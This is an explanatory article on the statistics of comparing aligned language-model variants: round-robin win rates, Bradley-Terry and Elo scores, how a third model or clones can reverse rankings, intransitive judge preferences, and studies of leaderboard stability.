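# How round-robin win rates can mislead when comparing aligned model variants

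## What is a round-robin win rate, and why is it used to compare aligned variants?

A round-robin win rate ranks competitors by the average share of games each one wins when they all play one another, as in a football league. In language model research, the competitors are often variants of one model. Developers start from the same base model, or from closely related ones, and change the alignment training (the training meant to make a model behave as they intend), a setting, or the checkpoint at which they stop. In each game, two models answer the same prompt, and a judge, either a person or another language model, picks the better answer.

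In a typical case, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) compares three variants: a baseline, a second model further trained on about 2,800 expert-approved answers grounded in Islamic ethics and law, and a third also trained on about 5,400 pairs of better and worse answers. Questions like these have no answer key, so the team wrote 150 new prompts and had domain experts compare the answers blind. The experts preferred the second model to the baseline in 51.3% of judgments and preferred the baseline in 14.4%.

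Helpfulness and harmlessness also lack an answer key. In *SHARD* (2026), a language model, Gemma-4-31B, judges pairs of answers to the same prompt. For helpfulness, it picks the answer that better meets the user's underlying need for information, and for harmlessness, it flags the more harmful answer. On a sample of 50 comparisons, it agreed with the majority of human raters 75.5% of the time on helpfulness and 81.6% on harmlessness. These figures give a rough idea of how noisy a single verdict can be, though the sample is small.

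### From answers to a win matrix

A team might give three variants, A, B and C, the same 200 prompts and keep one answer from each variant per prompt. Language models pick their words partly at random, so even the way the answers are generated can affect the ranking. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) ranks an 8-billion-parameter model and compressed copies of it by their average win rates against each other, and the ranking changes when the models share the same random draws.

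Next the team forms every pair of variants. K variants make K(K−1)/2 pairs, so ten variants make 45. Language-model judges often favor the answer in a particular position regardless of its content, so the team shows the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping the order. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) records a win only when both verdicts agree and a draw otherwise. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, average the judge's preference over the two orders. For plain verdicts without ties, the two rules give the same score, since a win and a loss average to one half, which is also the value of a draw.

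A's win rate against B is A's wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of comparisons. If A wins on 130 prompts, ties on 40 and loses on 30, its win rate is (130 + 20)/200, or 0.75. By the same rule, the experts' judgments in the study by Sencar and colleagues gave the second model a win rate of about 68% against the baseline. The third model's win rate against the second was about 54%, a lead that was not statistically significant.

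Counting a tie as half a win for each side discards information about how good the tied answers were. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) let people vote between computer games that coding agents had built, with "both bad" as one option. That vote is scored exactly like a tie between two good games. Likewise, a tie between two harmful answers affects a win rate in the same way as a tie between two harmless ones.

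The team then puts the win rates in a table, the win matrix. Each row holds one variant's results against the others, and the average of the row is that variant's round-robin win rate. The numbers here are invented:

| | against A | against B | against C | round-robin win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.825 |
| B | 0.25 | – | 0.75 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | – | 0.175 |

Write p_ij for the win rate of model i against model j, and K for the number of models in the pool, meaning the set of models that the team compares with one another. The score of model i is

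w_i = (1/(K−1)) × (the sum of p_ij over all opponents j)

Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, call the round-robin win rate the Borda score, a name it shares with an old voting method. It is the chance that model i beats an opponent drawn at random from the pool. Every opponent has the same weight, even one that nobody would release.

The three scores in the table average 1/2, and would whatever the judge preferred. Each pair contributes two entries to the matrix, p_ij and p_ji, which add to 1. With K variants, there are K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the entries sum to K(K−1)/2. Each score is a row's sum divided by K−1, so the K scores sum to K/2 and average 1/2.

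This means one variant's score can rise only if another's falls. If a new training recipe made all three variants equally more helpful, and the judge's preferences between them stayed the same, the table would not change. A score of 0.825 describes a variant's standing relative to the others in this pool, and adding or removing a third model can sometimes reverse the order of two variants.

The one-half rule depends on how a team handles ties. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, uses the same formula but counts a tie as a win for neither side. On one of its benchmarks, 4 of 168 pairs tied, which lowers the average to about 0.49. A judge that often declares ties would lower it much further.

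### Cheaper and simpler scores

A team can avoid most of these comparisons by choosing one reference model and comparing every variant only with that model. This gives a fixed-baseline win rate. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report their main results this way in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. They trained three open models with several competing alignment methods and measured how often each trained model beat the model it started from. This is the natural way to test whether training improved on the starting point. In the invented table, with C as the baseline, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.75, and neither score changes when a fourth variant is added.

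Comparing each model with a single baseline takes far fewer comparisons than testing all pairs, but the ranking then depends on the baseline. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on 750 prompts. Testing all pairs took 173,250 comparisons per judge, while using a single baseline took 16,500. They tried each model as the baseline and measured how well the resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from all pairs, where 1 means the two are identical. The correlation ranged from 0.818 with o3, the strongest model in the set, to 0.957 with a middling model. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so using it as the baseline gave no information on those prompts about which of the other models was better.

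Round robins are popular partly because each model meets several opponents, so no single odd matchup decides its place. Xu and colleagues found that a round robin, with scores fitted by the Bradley-Terry model described below, matched human rankings more closely than comparison against a fixed baseline did. The correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3% on one measure and from 95.0% to 96.4% on another. The gain is modest, and the 20 models tested came from many different developers, which makes them easier to rank than a few nearly identical variants.

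Instead of comparing answers, the judge can grade each one alone, say from 0 to 100. That grade doesn't depend on what else is in the pool, but language models are often poor graders. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) examined 480 answers graded by a cheap judge and found that 61% of the grades were exactly 0.85. The grades had a correlation of only 0.39 with those of a stronger model. Yet when ties were excluded, the two models' grades agreed on which of two answers was better in 73.6% of pairs.

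Other papers report the same problem with separate grades. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of answer pairs received identical grades, while asking the judge directly which answer was better almost always produced a choice and recovered information that the grades had hidden. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that when a judge supplied the reward in training, separate grades for each group of answers fell within about a quarter of the scale, and pairwise verdicts worked better. Bai and colleagues score the look of a 3D world by comparison, because it is "easier to compare than to rate", but grade narrower matters, such as whether the controls respond, one moment at a time.

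Forcing a choice can also make answers look more different than they are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave paired answers average grades that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, with no significant difference overall. When asked to choose, the same models still picked winners, but on many questions the winner changed if the question was repeated. Comparisons also cannot show that an answer is good enough, and Sood warns that win rates are insufficient on their own where a developer needs an absolute safety threshold. A variant that gives bomb-making instructions in one answer out of ten could rank first in a pool where the other variants do so in five out of ten.

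### Strengths, odds and Elo points

Many teams go one step further and fit a statistical model to the comparisons. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength s, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

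The same statement is simpler in terms of odds. A win rate p corresponds to odds of p/(1−p), so 0.75 means odds of three to one. Under Bradley-Terry, the logarithm of the odds that i beats j is s_i − s_j.

It follows that the log-odds gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so if A beats B at three to one and B beats C at three to one, A must beat C at nine to one, a win rate of 0.90. The win rates in the invented table fit this rule exactly.

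That is a strong assumption. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that a matrix for n competitors has n(n−1)/2 win rates that could vary freely, while the model has only n−1 free numbers, because adding a constant to every strength leaves the predicted win rates unchanged. For ten variants, nine numbers have to account for 45 win rates. Shan and colleagues prove that when the model fits, ranking by round-robin win rate gives the same order as ranking by strength.

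Elo scores, familiar from chess, are Bradley-Terry strengths on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A 100-point lead gives odds of about 1.78 to one, or a 64% win rate. For a model that already wins 90% of the time, gaining 100 points would raise its win rate only to about 94%. Developers use this scale to track one model through its training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, successive rounds of fine-tuning added about 100 points, raising the model's implied win rate against a reference model from roughly 24% to 37%.

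"Elo" also refers to the older procedure that updates scores after each game. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that its results depend heavily on game order, and that Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models' answers, switched to Bradley-Terry for steadier scores.

### When the numbers do not fit

Real win rates don't have to follow the multiplication of odds. Suppose A beat C in 80% of comparisons instead of 90%, with the other win rates unchanged. A would still beat B and C, and B would still beat C, so the order would be clear. But no three strengths produce win rates of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.80. A win rate that differs from what the others imply under Bradley-Terry, without contradicting the order, is called a soft violation. In a real example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, which had 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. These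 imply that GPT-4-Turbo should also have had 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it had 0.72.

A cycle is a more extreme failure. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in more than half of comparisons, as in rock-paper-scissors. Fang and colleagues use that game as their example of preferences that no set of strengths can reproduce. Suppose each winner takes 60% of comparisons. The first two results imply that A should beat C about 69% of the time, but A wins only 40%. The cycle is not visible in the round-robin win rates. Each variant averages 0.60 and 0.40, so all three score 0.50, as three identical models would.

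### Two criteria at once

Alignment teams usually want a model that is both helpful and harmless, but these aims can conflict, since a refusal may be safe but useless. They therefore run the comparisons separately for each criterion and draw a tradeoff plot, with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other. They hope to find a Pareto improvement, a change that makes the model better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Ignoring sampling error, a new variant is a Pareto improvement if it beats the old one in 58% of helpfulness comparisons and 50% of harmlessness comparisons. If it wins only 45% on harmlessness, the team has traded some harmlessness for helpfulness. Shan and colleagues use a stricter version, in which one model dominates another only if it is better on every criterion.

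Claims of this kind have been prominent in alignment research. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that Anthropic presented Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles, as a Pareto improvement because it gave more harmlessness at the same level of helpfulness. The 58% and 50% in the example above are results of the new variant against the old one, whereas a plot of round-robin win rates shows each variant's average against the whole pool.

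## Can a third model reverse the order of two variants?

Yes. A third model can put B ahead of A even when the judge usually prefers A's answers to B's.

Subtracting one score from the other shows how. A's score is its win rate against B plus its win rates against all the third models, divided by K−1. B's score has the same form, with 1 − p_AB as B's win rate against A. The gap between them is therefore

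w_A − w_B = [(2p_AB − 1) + the sum over third models k of (p_Ak − p_Bk)] / (K−1)

The first term is A's margin over B in their direct comparison. If A wins 55% and B wins 45%, the margin is 0.10. Each of the other terms compares A's and B's results against a single third model, and is negative if B did better.

In a pool of ten variants, each variant's overall win rate averages nine matchups, and only one of A's nine is against B. If A beats B 55% of the time, B matches A's overall win rate by doing just 1.25 percentage points better than A, on average, against the other eight models. If A beats B 70% of the time, B needs an average advantage of only five points.

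### A worked reversal

In an invented example, A beats B in 55% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 75%. With only A and B in the pool, A leads. Adding C changes A's total win rate minus B's by 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15, which outweighs A's direct margin of 0.10, so B leads with an average win rate of 0.60 to A's 0.575.

If we add a fourth model, D, which A beats 90% of the time and B beats 60% of the time, the sum rises by 0.30 and A leads again, with a win rate of 0.683 to B's 0.60.

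These results contain no cycle, because A beats B, C and D, and B beats C and D. The result between C and D doesn't affect A's or B's score. In the pool of three, A wins both of its matches but finishes second.

A clone is a competitor whose results are the same, or nearly the same, as those of another in the pool. Each further clone of C adds another −0.15 to the sum. With n copies of C and one of D, the gap is (0.40 − 0.15n)/(n + 2), so B regains the lead at the third copy:

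| Pool | A's score | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.550 | 0.450 | A |
| A, B, C | 0.575 | 0.600 | B |
| A, B, C, D | 0.683 | 0.600 | A |
| A, B, two copies of C, D | 0.663 | 0.638 | A |
| A, B, three copies of C, D | 0.650 | 0.660 | B |
| A, B, ten copies of C, D | 0.621 | 0.713 | B |

As more copies of C are added, the scores of A and B approach their win rates against C, 0.60 and 0.75. The ranking of A and B then depends almost entirely on which beats C more often.

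Adding an exact copy of A or B, by contrast, always reinforces the direct result. A copy of A splits its comparisons evenly with A and beats B 55% of the time, so it adds 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 to the sum in A's favor. A copy of B adds the same amount, 0.55 − 0.50. In the pool of A, B and C, one copy of A would bring A and B level at 0.55, and a second would put A ahead.

If A beats B and does at least as well as B against every third model, then no term in the formula favors B, so removing or cloning any of those third models cannot put B ahead. A team with a full win matrix can check the condition by comparing A's row with B's.

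Under an exact Bradley-Terry model, the check always succeeds, because the stronger of two competitors has the higher win rate against every opponent. A reversal can therefore occur only if the results depart from that model, or if sampling error makes them appear to. In the example, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C about 79% of the time, but A wins only 60%.

Small departures are enough to decide the order when two models are close. In the earlier example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level head to head. A round robin of those two and Claude 3 Opus would place GPT-4-Turbo first, with a win rate of 0.61 to GPT-4o's 0.59, entirely because of their results against Claude 3 Opus.

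### The Borda count and irrelevant alternatives

This behavior is well known from elections. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. Dividing a candidate's total points across all voters by the maximum possible gives its average win rate against the others.

To see the connection, treat each prompt as a voter. Here is one way the judge could rank the answers to 100 prompts and produce exactly the win rates above:

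| Judge's ranking, best first | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 |
| A, C, B | 25 |
| B, A, C | 5 |
| B, C, A | 40 |

A has the best answer on 55 prompts and the worst on 40. A variant might get these results if it answered most prompts very well but refused many of the rest. B has the best answer on 45 prompts and the worst on 25. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 115 points and B gets 120. Dividing by the maximum of 200 gives the scores of 0.575 and 0.60.

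C's effect comes from the prompts where its answer ranks between A's and B's. On 40 prompts, B ranks first and A last, so B gets an extra point over A for beating C. On another 25, the order is reversed and A gets the extra point. These points are at best a very rough measure of how much better the winning answer was, because they depend on where C's answers happen to fall, and a team may have put C in the pool for unrelated reasons.

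In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one, *independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the order of A and B depend only on how voters compare A with B. The Borda count violates this condition, but that doesn't automatically disqualify it. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no way of combining rankings can satisfy this condition together with a few other reasonable ones.

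Under pairwise majority, A ranks above B if A wins more than half of their direct comparisons, so no third model can reverse their order. However, the majorities can form a cycle, in which case they give no ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes this tradeoff as the basic choice between pairwise majority and round-robin win rates.

One analysis of two sets of test results treated each task as a voter. The first set covered 22 models on 57 school and professional subjects, and the second covered 4,507 models on 24 reasoning tasks. Each set had a Condorcet winner, a model that beat every other model on most of the tasks on which the two differed. Cycles therefore did not affect first place in either ranking, although they could have occurred lower down.

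Majority rule also discards the margin of each win, so a 51% win rate counts the same as a 95% win rate. With a few hundred prompts, 51% is indistinguishable from a tie. A team that wants to know how much better A is than B needs the win rate itself.

### The HELM benchmark

The clearest historical case is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched in 2022. HELM scored each model on several scenarios, such as answering medical questions or translating text. It then computed each model's *mean win rate*, the share of other models it outscored on a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. This is the arithmetic of a round robin, with scenarios in place of prompts and score comparisons in place of a judge.

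HELM used mean win rates because its scenarios had different metrics, and averaging an accuracy with a translation score makes little sense. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), which describes a slimmed-down version of the benchmark, gives this reason and adds that a mean win rate "cannot be interpreted in isolation" because it depends on which models are in the comparison.

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) examined HELM's results for 37 models on 16 scenarios. The top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether a smaller model, Cohere Medium, was in the pool.

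Perlitz and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small example. Model A scores 10, 10 and 10 on three scenarios, and model B scores 12, 12 and 8. B has the higher average and wins two of the three scenarios. Adding a worse model, C, which scores 9, 9 and 9, leaves A and B tied with a mean win rate of two thirds each, because A beats C on every scenario while B loses to C on the last. Adding a second copy of C would put A ahead, by 0.78 to 0.67.

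They argue that this should be the normal case, because developers often release one model in several sizes. These sizes tend to be good at the same things, so the largest beats the smaller ones on nearly every scenario, while a competing model from outside the family beats them on only some.

That argument applies only partly to variants compared by a judge. HELM counts any difference in score as a full win, however small, so a slightly better sibling can win every scenario. A judge who sees two nearly identical answers will usually call a tie or pick roughly at random, which gives a win rate near one half. As the example with copies of A showed, a sibling with that win rate supports the direct result. A sibling could still reverse the order if the judge notices some small improvement, such as tidier formatting, and prefers the newer checkpoint nearly every time.

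According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM's 2025 leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, ranked models by mean score instead of mean win rate because the mean win rate depends on the set of models and is sensitive to small changes in scores. The leaderboard launched with 22 models and five scenarios (Stanford CRFM, 2025). A later leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), also gives mean scores, such as 0.786 for the best model with openly available weights. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM has added no new evaluations since it entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026.

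Most alignment teams cannot simply copy this solution. HELM scored every model separately on every scenario, then converted those scores into wins and losses. A team that compares answers in pairs for helpfulness or harmlessness has only the wins and losses, and grading each answer alone would bring back unreliable grades.

### Removing and adding models on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, scores models by Bradley-Terry strength instead of plain averages. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) connect such scores to the Borda count and find that they depend on the pool in the same way.

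One study used a public set of more than 100,000 votes on 55 models. For each family of models, such as Claude or Llama, it ranked all the other models twice, once with the votes involving that family and once without them. Including a family moved some of the other models by one to four places. The Claude family had the largest effect, probably because its strongest member had taken part in about 14,000 comparisons, more than any other model.

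Some models also ranked higher when other models from their own family were included. Claude 3 Sonnet rose two places among the non-Claude models when the other Claude models were included, and one version of Google's Gemma rose two places in the same way.

Dropping a model family also drops data, which could change a ranking by itself. To test this, Fleisig and colleagues removed the same number of votes at random. Random removal accounted for some of the movement, but the gains that other models got from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families were larger than it could produce.

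For 42% of the models, the presence of a single other model was also enough to raise their rank by at least one place. The presence of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the most comparisons, raised six models by one to three places. For 38% of the models, adding or removing one other model raised their rank more than any of five random removals of the same size.

They also tested the effect of clones. For each model, they searched the pool for the competitor whose duplication would help it most, then added ten copies of that competitor with identical results. Most models rose one to seven places, though one rose from 19th to 4th. The average rise was 2.7 places.

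These figures describe a worst case, since the search picked the most favorable competitor each time. Chance probably played a part too. Each pair of models has only about 70 votes on average, so some win rates are off by several points, and copying a model's results ten times multiplies the effect of those errors along with that of real differences.

The models that changed rank most easily were those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores, where a small change in score can move a model several places. Variants trained from one base may form such a cluster.

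A modified scoring rule helped only with the extreme cases. When Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by high-ranked models, the largest jump fell from 15 places to 8, but the average jump rose slightly, from 2.7 places to 2.8.

Another 2026 study looked at what happens when a model leaves the pool, as when its developer retires it. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, estimated which model had the most influence on each of several rankings, removed it, and recalculated the rest. The results for the language-model datasets varied a lot:

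| Dataset | Share of comparisons removed | Models that changed place | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena 55k (general chat) | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places |
| Arena LLM Judges (general chat) | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places |
| MT-Bench (a smaller, expert-curated set) | 30.3% | 0 | none |

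In the first dataset, 28 of the 63 remaining models changed rank, and there were five changes to the top ten. But the ranking as a whole stayed much the same, since the reported change in rank correlation implies that only about 1.5% of model pairs swapped order. Pool effects matter mainly for models that were already close, and someone comparing the best model with the worst can ignore them.

Removing a model does not change any direct comparison between the remaining models. The 28 models moved only because their results against the removed model no longer counted. However, the study did not separate lasting differences in matchups from sampling noise, and the two need different remedies.

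In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that Bradley-Terry describes the voters perfectly, so the true order never depends on which models are in the pool. A new competitor can therefore change the fitted ranking only by chance. They prove that its effect on any other model's probability of coming first is at most proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves this limit.

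If adding C reverses the order of A and B because of bad luck on a few prompts, collecting more prompts will correct the order. But if B really beats C 75% of the time and A really beats C 60% of the time, more prompts will only make the reversal more certain.

Hays and colleagues also describe a "lottery ticket" effect. Each clone that a developer submits gets its own random draw of votes, so the best-placed clone tends to look better than the model really is. They give similar checkpoints from one training run as an example of clones. If ten identical checkpoints were compared in a round robin with 200 prompts per pair, the leader would typically score roughly 52% to 54% by chance.

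### When the average is the right number

A round-robin win rate is still meaningful as the chance of beating a random opponent from the pool. If the pool represents the opponents that matter, a ranking that changes with the pool is desirable.

Suppose C is a rival company's product, and customers will choose between C and whichever variant the team releases. If they would prefer B to C 75% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time, the team should release B, even though A narrowly beats B head to head. The comparisons with C are more useful here than the direct comparison between A and B.

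Simple counting is also statistically robust, because it needs no assumptions about how strengths produce wins and no single verdict matters much. With ten variants and 200 prompts, reversing one verdict moves a score by 1/1,800, or about 0.06 percentage points.

A variant's average win rate is also less noisy than its win rate against any single opponent. For evenly matched variants, the win rate of one pair on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging over nine opponents reduces this to about 1.2 points if all the verdicts are independent. The reduction is smaller, to about 2.3 points, if the judge ranks the ten answers to each prompt consistently, because one good answer then wins several comparisons at once. If Bradley-Terry holds, the extra matches provide information about A and B, and the round robin is a better guide to their order than the direct comparison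 alone.

Gordienko and colleagues find that HELM-style mean win rates are harder to game than plain averages or pairwise majority. They calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. On the set of 57 subjects, the typical number was 16 under a plain average of scores, 29 under pairwise majority and 44.5 under mean win rate. A few very high scores can lift a plain average, but a high mean win rate requires beating many models on many tasks. However, a ranking that resists gaming can still change when a model joins or leaves.

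Whether the average is defensible depends on which models are in the pool, and a team's own checkpoints are a poor choice because no user will choose between the checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 3,500. The pool usually contains whatever the team saved, including failed experiments and several near-copies of the same run.

In the example with A, B, C and D, suppose C and D are two other training recipes. If the team saves five similar checkpoints of C and one of D, B leads A by 0.69 to 0.64. If it saves one of C and five of D, A leads B by 0.81 to 0.60. A, B and the judge's preferences are the same in both cases, so the order depends on how many checkpoints of C and D the team saved.

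A team can remove this problem by first averaging over the checkpoints of each recipe, so that every recipe counts once, but the ranking still depends on which recipes are in the pool. B leads if C is the only other recipe, and A leads if D is. Unless C or D represents something the released model will compete with, the team has no good reason to prefer one pool to the other.

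## Where do intransitive results come from, and how common are they?

Preferences are transitive if a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A cycle, in which the judge prefers C to A instead, breaks this rule outright. A soft violation is milder, but with one, adding a third model can still reverse the ranking of the other two.

Intransitive results can arise in three ways. The judge may contradict itself on a single prompt. The judge may be consistent on every prompt, but the team averages its verdicts across prompts or people that favor different variants. Or a single verdict may have to cover several criteria, such as accuracy and tone, that favor different variants. A better judge contradicts itself less often, but averaging its verdicts can still produce intransitive results.

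### A judge that contradicts itself

If a judge flips a coin for every comparison, three answers to a prompt produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. A real judge approaches that rate only when the answers are about equally good. These cycles mostly average out in a win matrix, because random choices don't consistently favor any model.

A judge's preference for one position is more dangerous. Suppose the judge always picks the answer it reads first, and the team always shows A before B, B before C and C before A. The judge then produces a cycle on every prompt, so adding prompts doesn't help. Showing each pair in both orders turns the cycle into three ties.

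Ties can be intransitive too. A judge may see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still notice that A is better than C. Someone comparing weights by hand would do the same if each weight were a gram heavier than the last. This pattern is reasonable, but many studies count it as a violation of transitivity, which makes their violation rates much higher.

### Averaging over different prompts or people

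Now take a judge that never contradicts itself. It compares variants X, Y and Z on three equally large groups of prompts:

| Group of prompts | Judge's ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Coding questions | X, Y, Z |
| Medical questions | Y, Z, X |
| Requests for emotional support | Z, X, Y |

X beats Y on the coding questions and the requests for support, so its win rate against Y is two thirds. In the same way, Y beats Z and Z beats X two thirds of the time. Each variant therefore has an average win rate of 0.5, and the three form a cycle even though the judge ranks the answers to every prompt in a clear order.

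If the team adds a clone of Z, Y's average rises to 0.556 and X's falls to 0.444, with Z at 0.5, even though X still beats Y on two thirds of the prompts. Y gains because it usually beats both copies of Z, and X drops because it usually loses to both.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, with voters in place of prompts. It can also arise among raters. If they split evenly among the three rank orders, their pooled votes form the same cycle, even though each rater is consistent.

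Adding up the three win rates around a cycle can help show where it came from. On any one prompt, a consistent judge can agree with at most two of the three statements "X beats Y", "Y beats Z" and "Z beats X", so its win rates add up to at most 2, which is their total in the example. If each were 0.70, the total would be 2.10, which is possible only if the judge was inconsistent on some prompts. A total of 2 or less could come from either a consistent or an inconsistent judge.

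Averaging over prompts can also cause soft violations without any cycle. Suppose that on half the prompts A beats B at odds of three to one, B beats C at three to one and A beats C at nine to one, as Bradley-Terry requires. On the other half, perhaps because the questions are easy, all three variants do equally well. The overall win rates are then 0.625 for A against B, 0.625 for B against C and 0.70 for A against C. Bradley-Terry fits each half of the prompts, but from the first two overall rates it would predict about 0.735 for A against C.

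With human raters, the average also depends on whose votes the team keeps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of human ratings used in alignment research. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper did not measure cycles, but a harmlessness win rate based on such votes could easily shift with the choice of raters.

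### Several criteria in one verdict

A judge can also produce a cycle on a single prompt by consistently applying a sensible rule. Suppose it is told to prefer the more helpful answer unless that answer is clearly more harmful, and it takes "clearly" to mean a gap of at least two points in harmlessness. Answer A deserves 8 points for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, B deserves 7 and 6, and C deserves 6 and 7. C then beats B and B beats A on helpfulness, but A beats C on harmlessness.

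The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules like this in 1969. They can produce cycles because the judge switches criteria between comparisons. A judge that always added the two scores with the same weights could not produce a cycle, because every answer would have a single total.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, tested whether judging criteria separately reduces cycles. They took 100 prompts, each with its own checklist, and generated several answers per prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model. The judge, Qwen3-14B, either gave one overall preference based on the whole checklist or compared the answers on one item at a time. Judging items separately made cycles less common but did not eliminate them. Combining criteria therefore explains some of the cycles, but judges' preferences can also form cycles on a single criterion.

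Judges may also change their criteria without being asked. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. Verdicts that depended on the order of the answers became 16.1% less common, and a broader measure of contradictions fell by 11.0%. These modest gains suggest that shifting criteria are only part of the problem.

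An alignment team that judges helpfulness and harmlessness separately avoids the crudest version of this. But helpfulness includes accuracy, completeness and clarity, and a judge can still weigh these differently from one pair to the next.

### The AlpacaEval study

Xu and colleagues published the most detailed study of intransitive judges at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They used answers from 20 models to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally ranks models by their win rate against GPT-4-Turbo. Their two judges were GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the team averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer.

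They measured intransitivity in two ways. The first is the share of prompts on which the judge's three preferences among three models contradict each other, counting a probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. For the second, which captures soft violations, they predicted each of the three probabilities from the other two under Bradley-Terry and measured how far the prediction was from the judge's actual probability.

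They chose four sets of three models with different gaps in quality. The second and fourth columns of numbers drop the tie band, so that only cycles count:

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (two large gaps) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (large, then small) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
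| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (small, then large) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (two small gaps) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, gave intransitive results on about 4% to 8% of prompts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker one, on 21% to 23%. Most of these violations involve near-ties. Without the tie band, no rate is above 3%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo no longer looks clearly worse. On the soft measure of intransitivity, however, it scored about twice as high as GPT-4-Turbo throughout.

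For GPT-4-Turbo, both measures were highest when all three models were similar. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted every set of three from the 20 models. Aligned variants are usually more alike than models from different companies, so intransitivity may be a greater problem when comparing them.

Answer order mattered a great deal. Swapping the two answers changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference in at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts. When the two orders were averaged, its preferences clustered near 0.5, which explains why so many of its violations involved ties. Showing GPT-4-Turbo both orders led to 17% to 44% fewer violations than choosing one order at random.

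In the set with two small gaps, almost all violations occurred on prompts where answer order affected GPT-4-Turbo's judgments. On 217 of the 805 prompts, it preferred the same answer in both orders in all three comparisons, and only one of those prompts was intransitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias cannot be the only cause, since violations also occur on prompts where order makes no difference. That is true, but this set contains only one such violation. The figures also don't prove that position bias causes the other 67, because order sways a judge most easily when the answers are nearly equal, and near-equality makes violations likely anyway.

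Asking the judge to reason before answering made its preferences depend less on order, but raised the number of intransitive prompts in the same set from 68 to 153. A checklist of yes-or-no questions lowered the number only slightly, from 68 to 64.

### From single prompts to whole models

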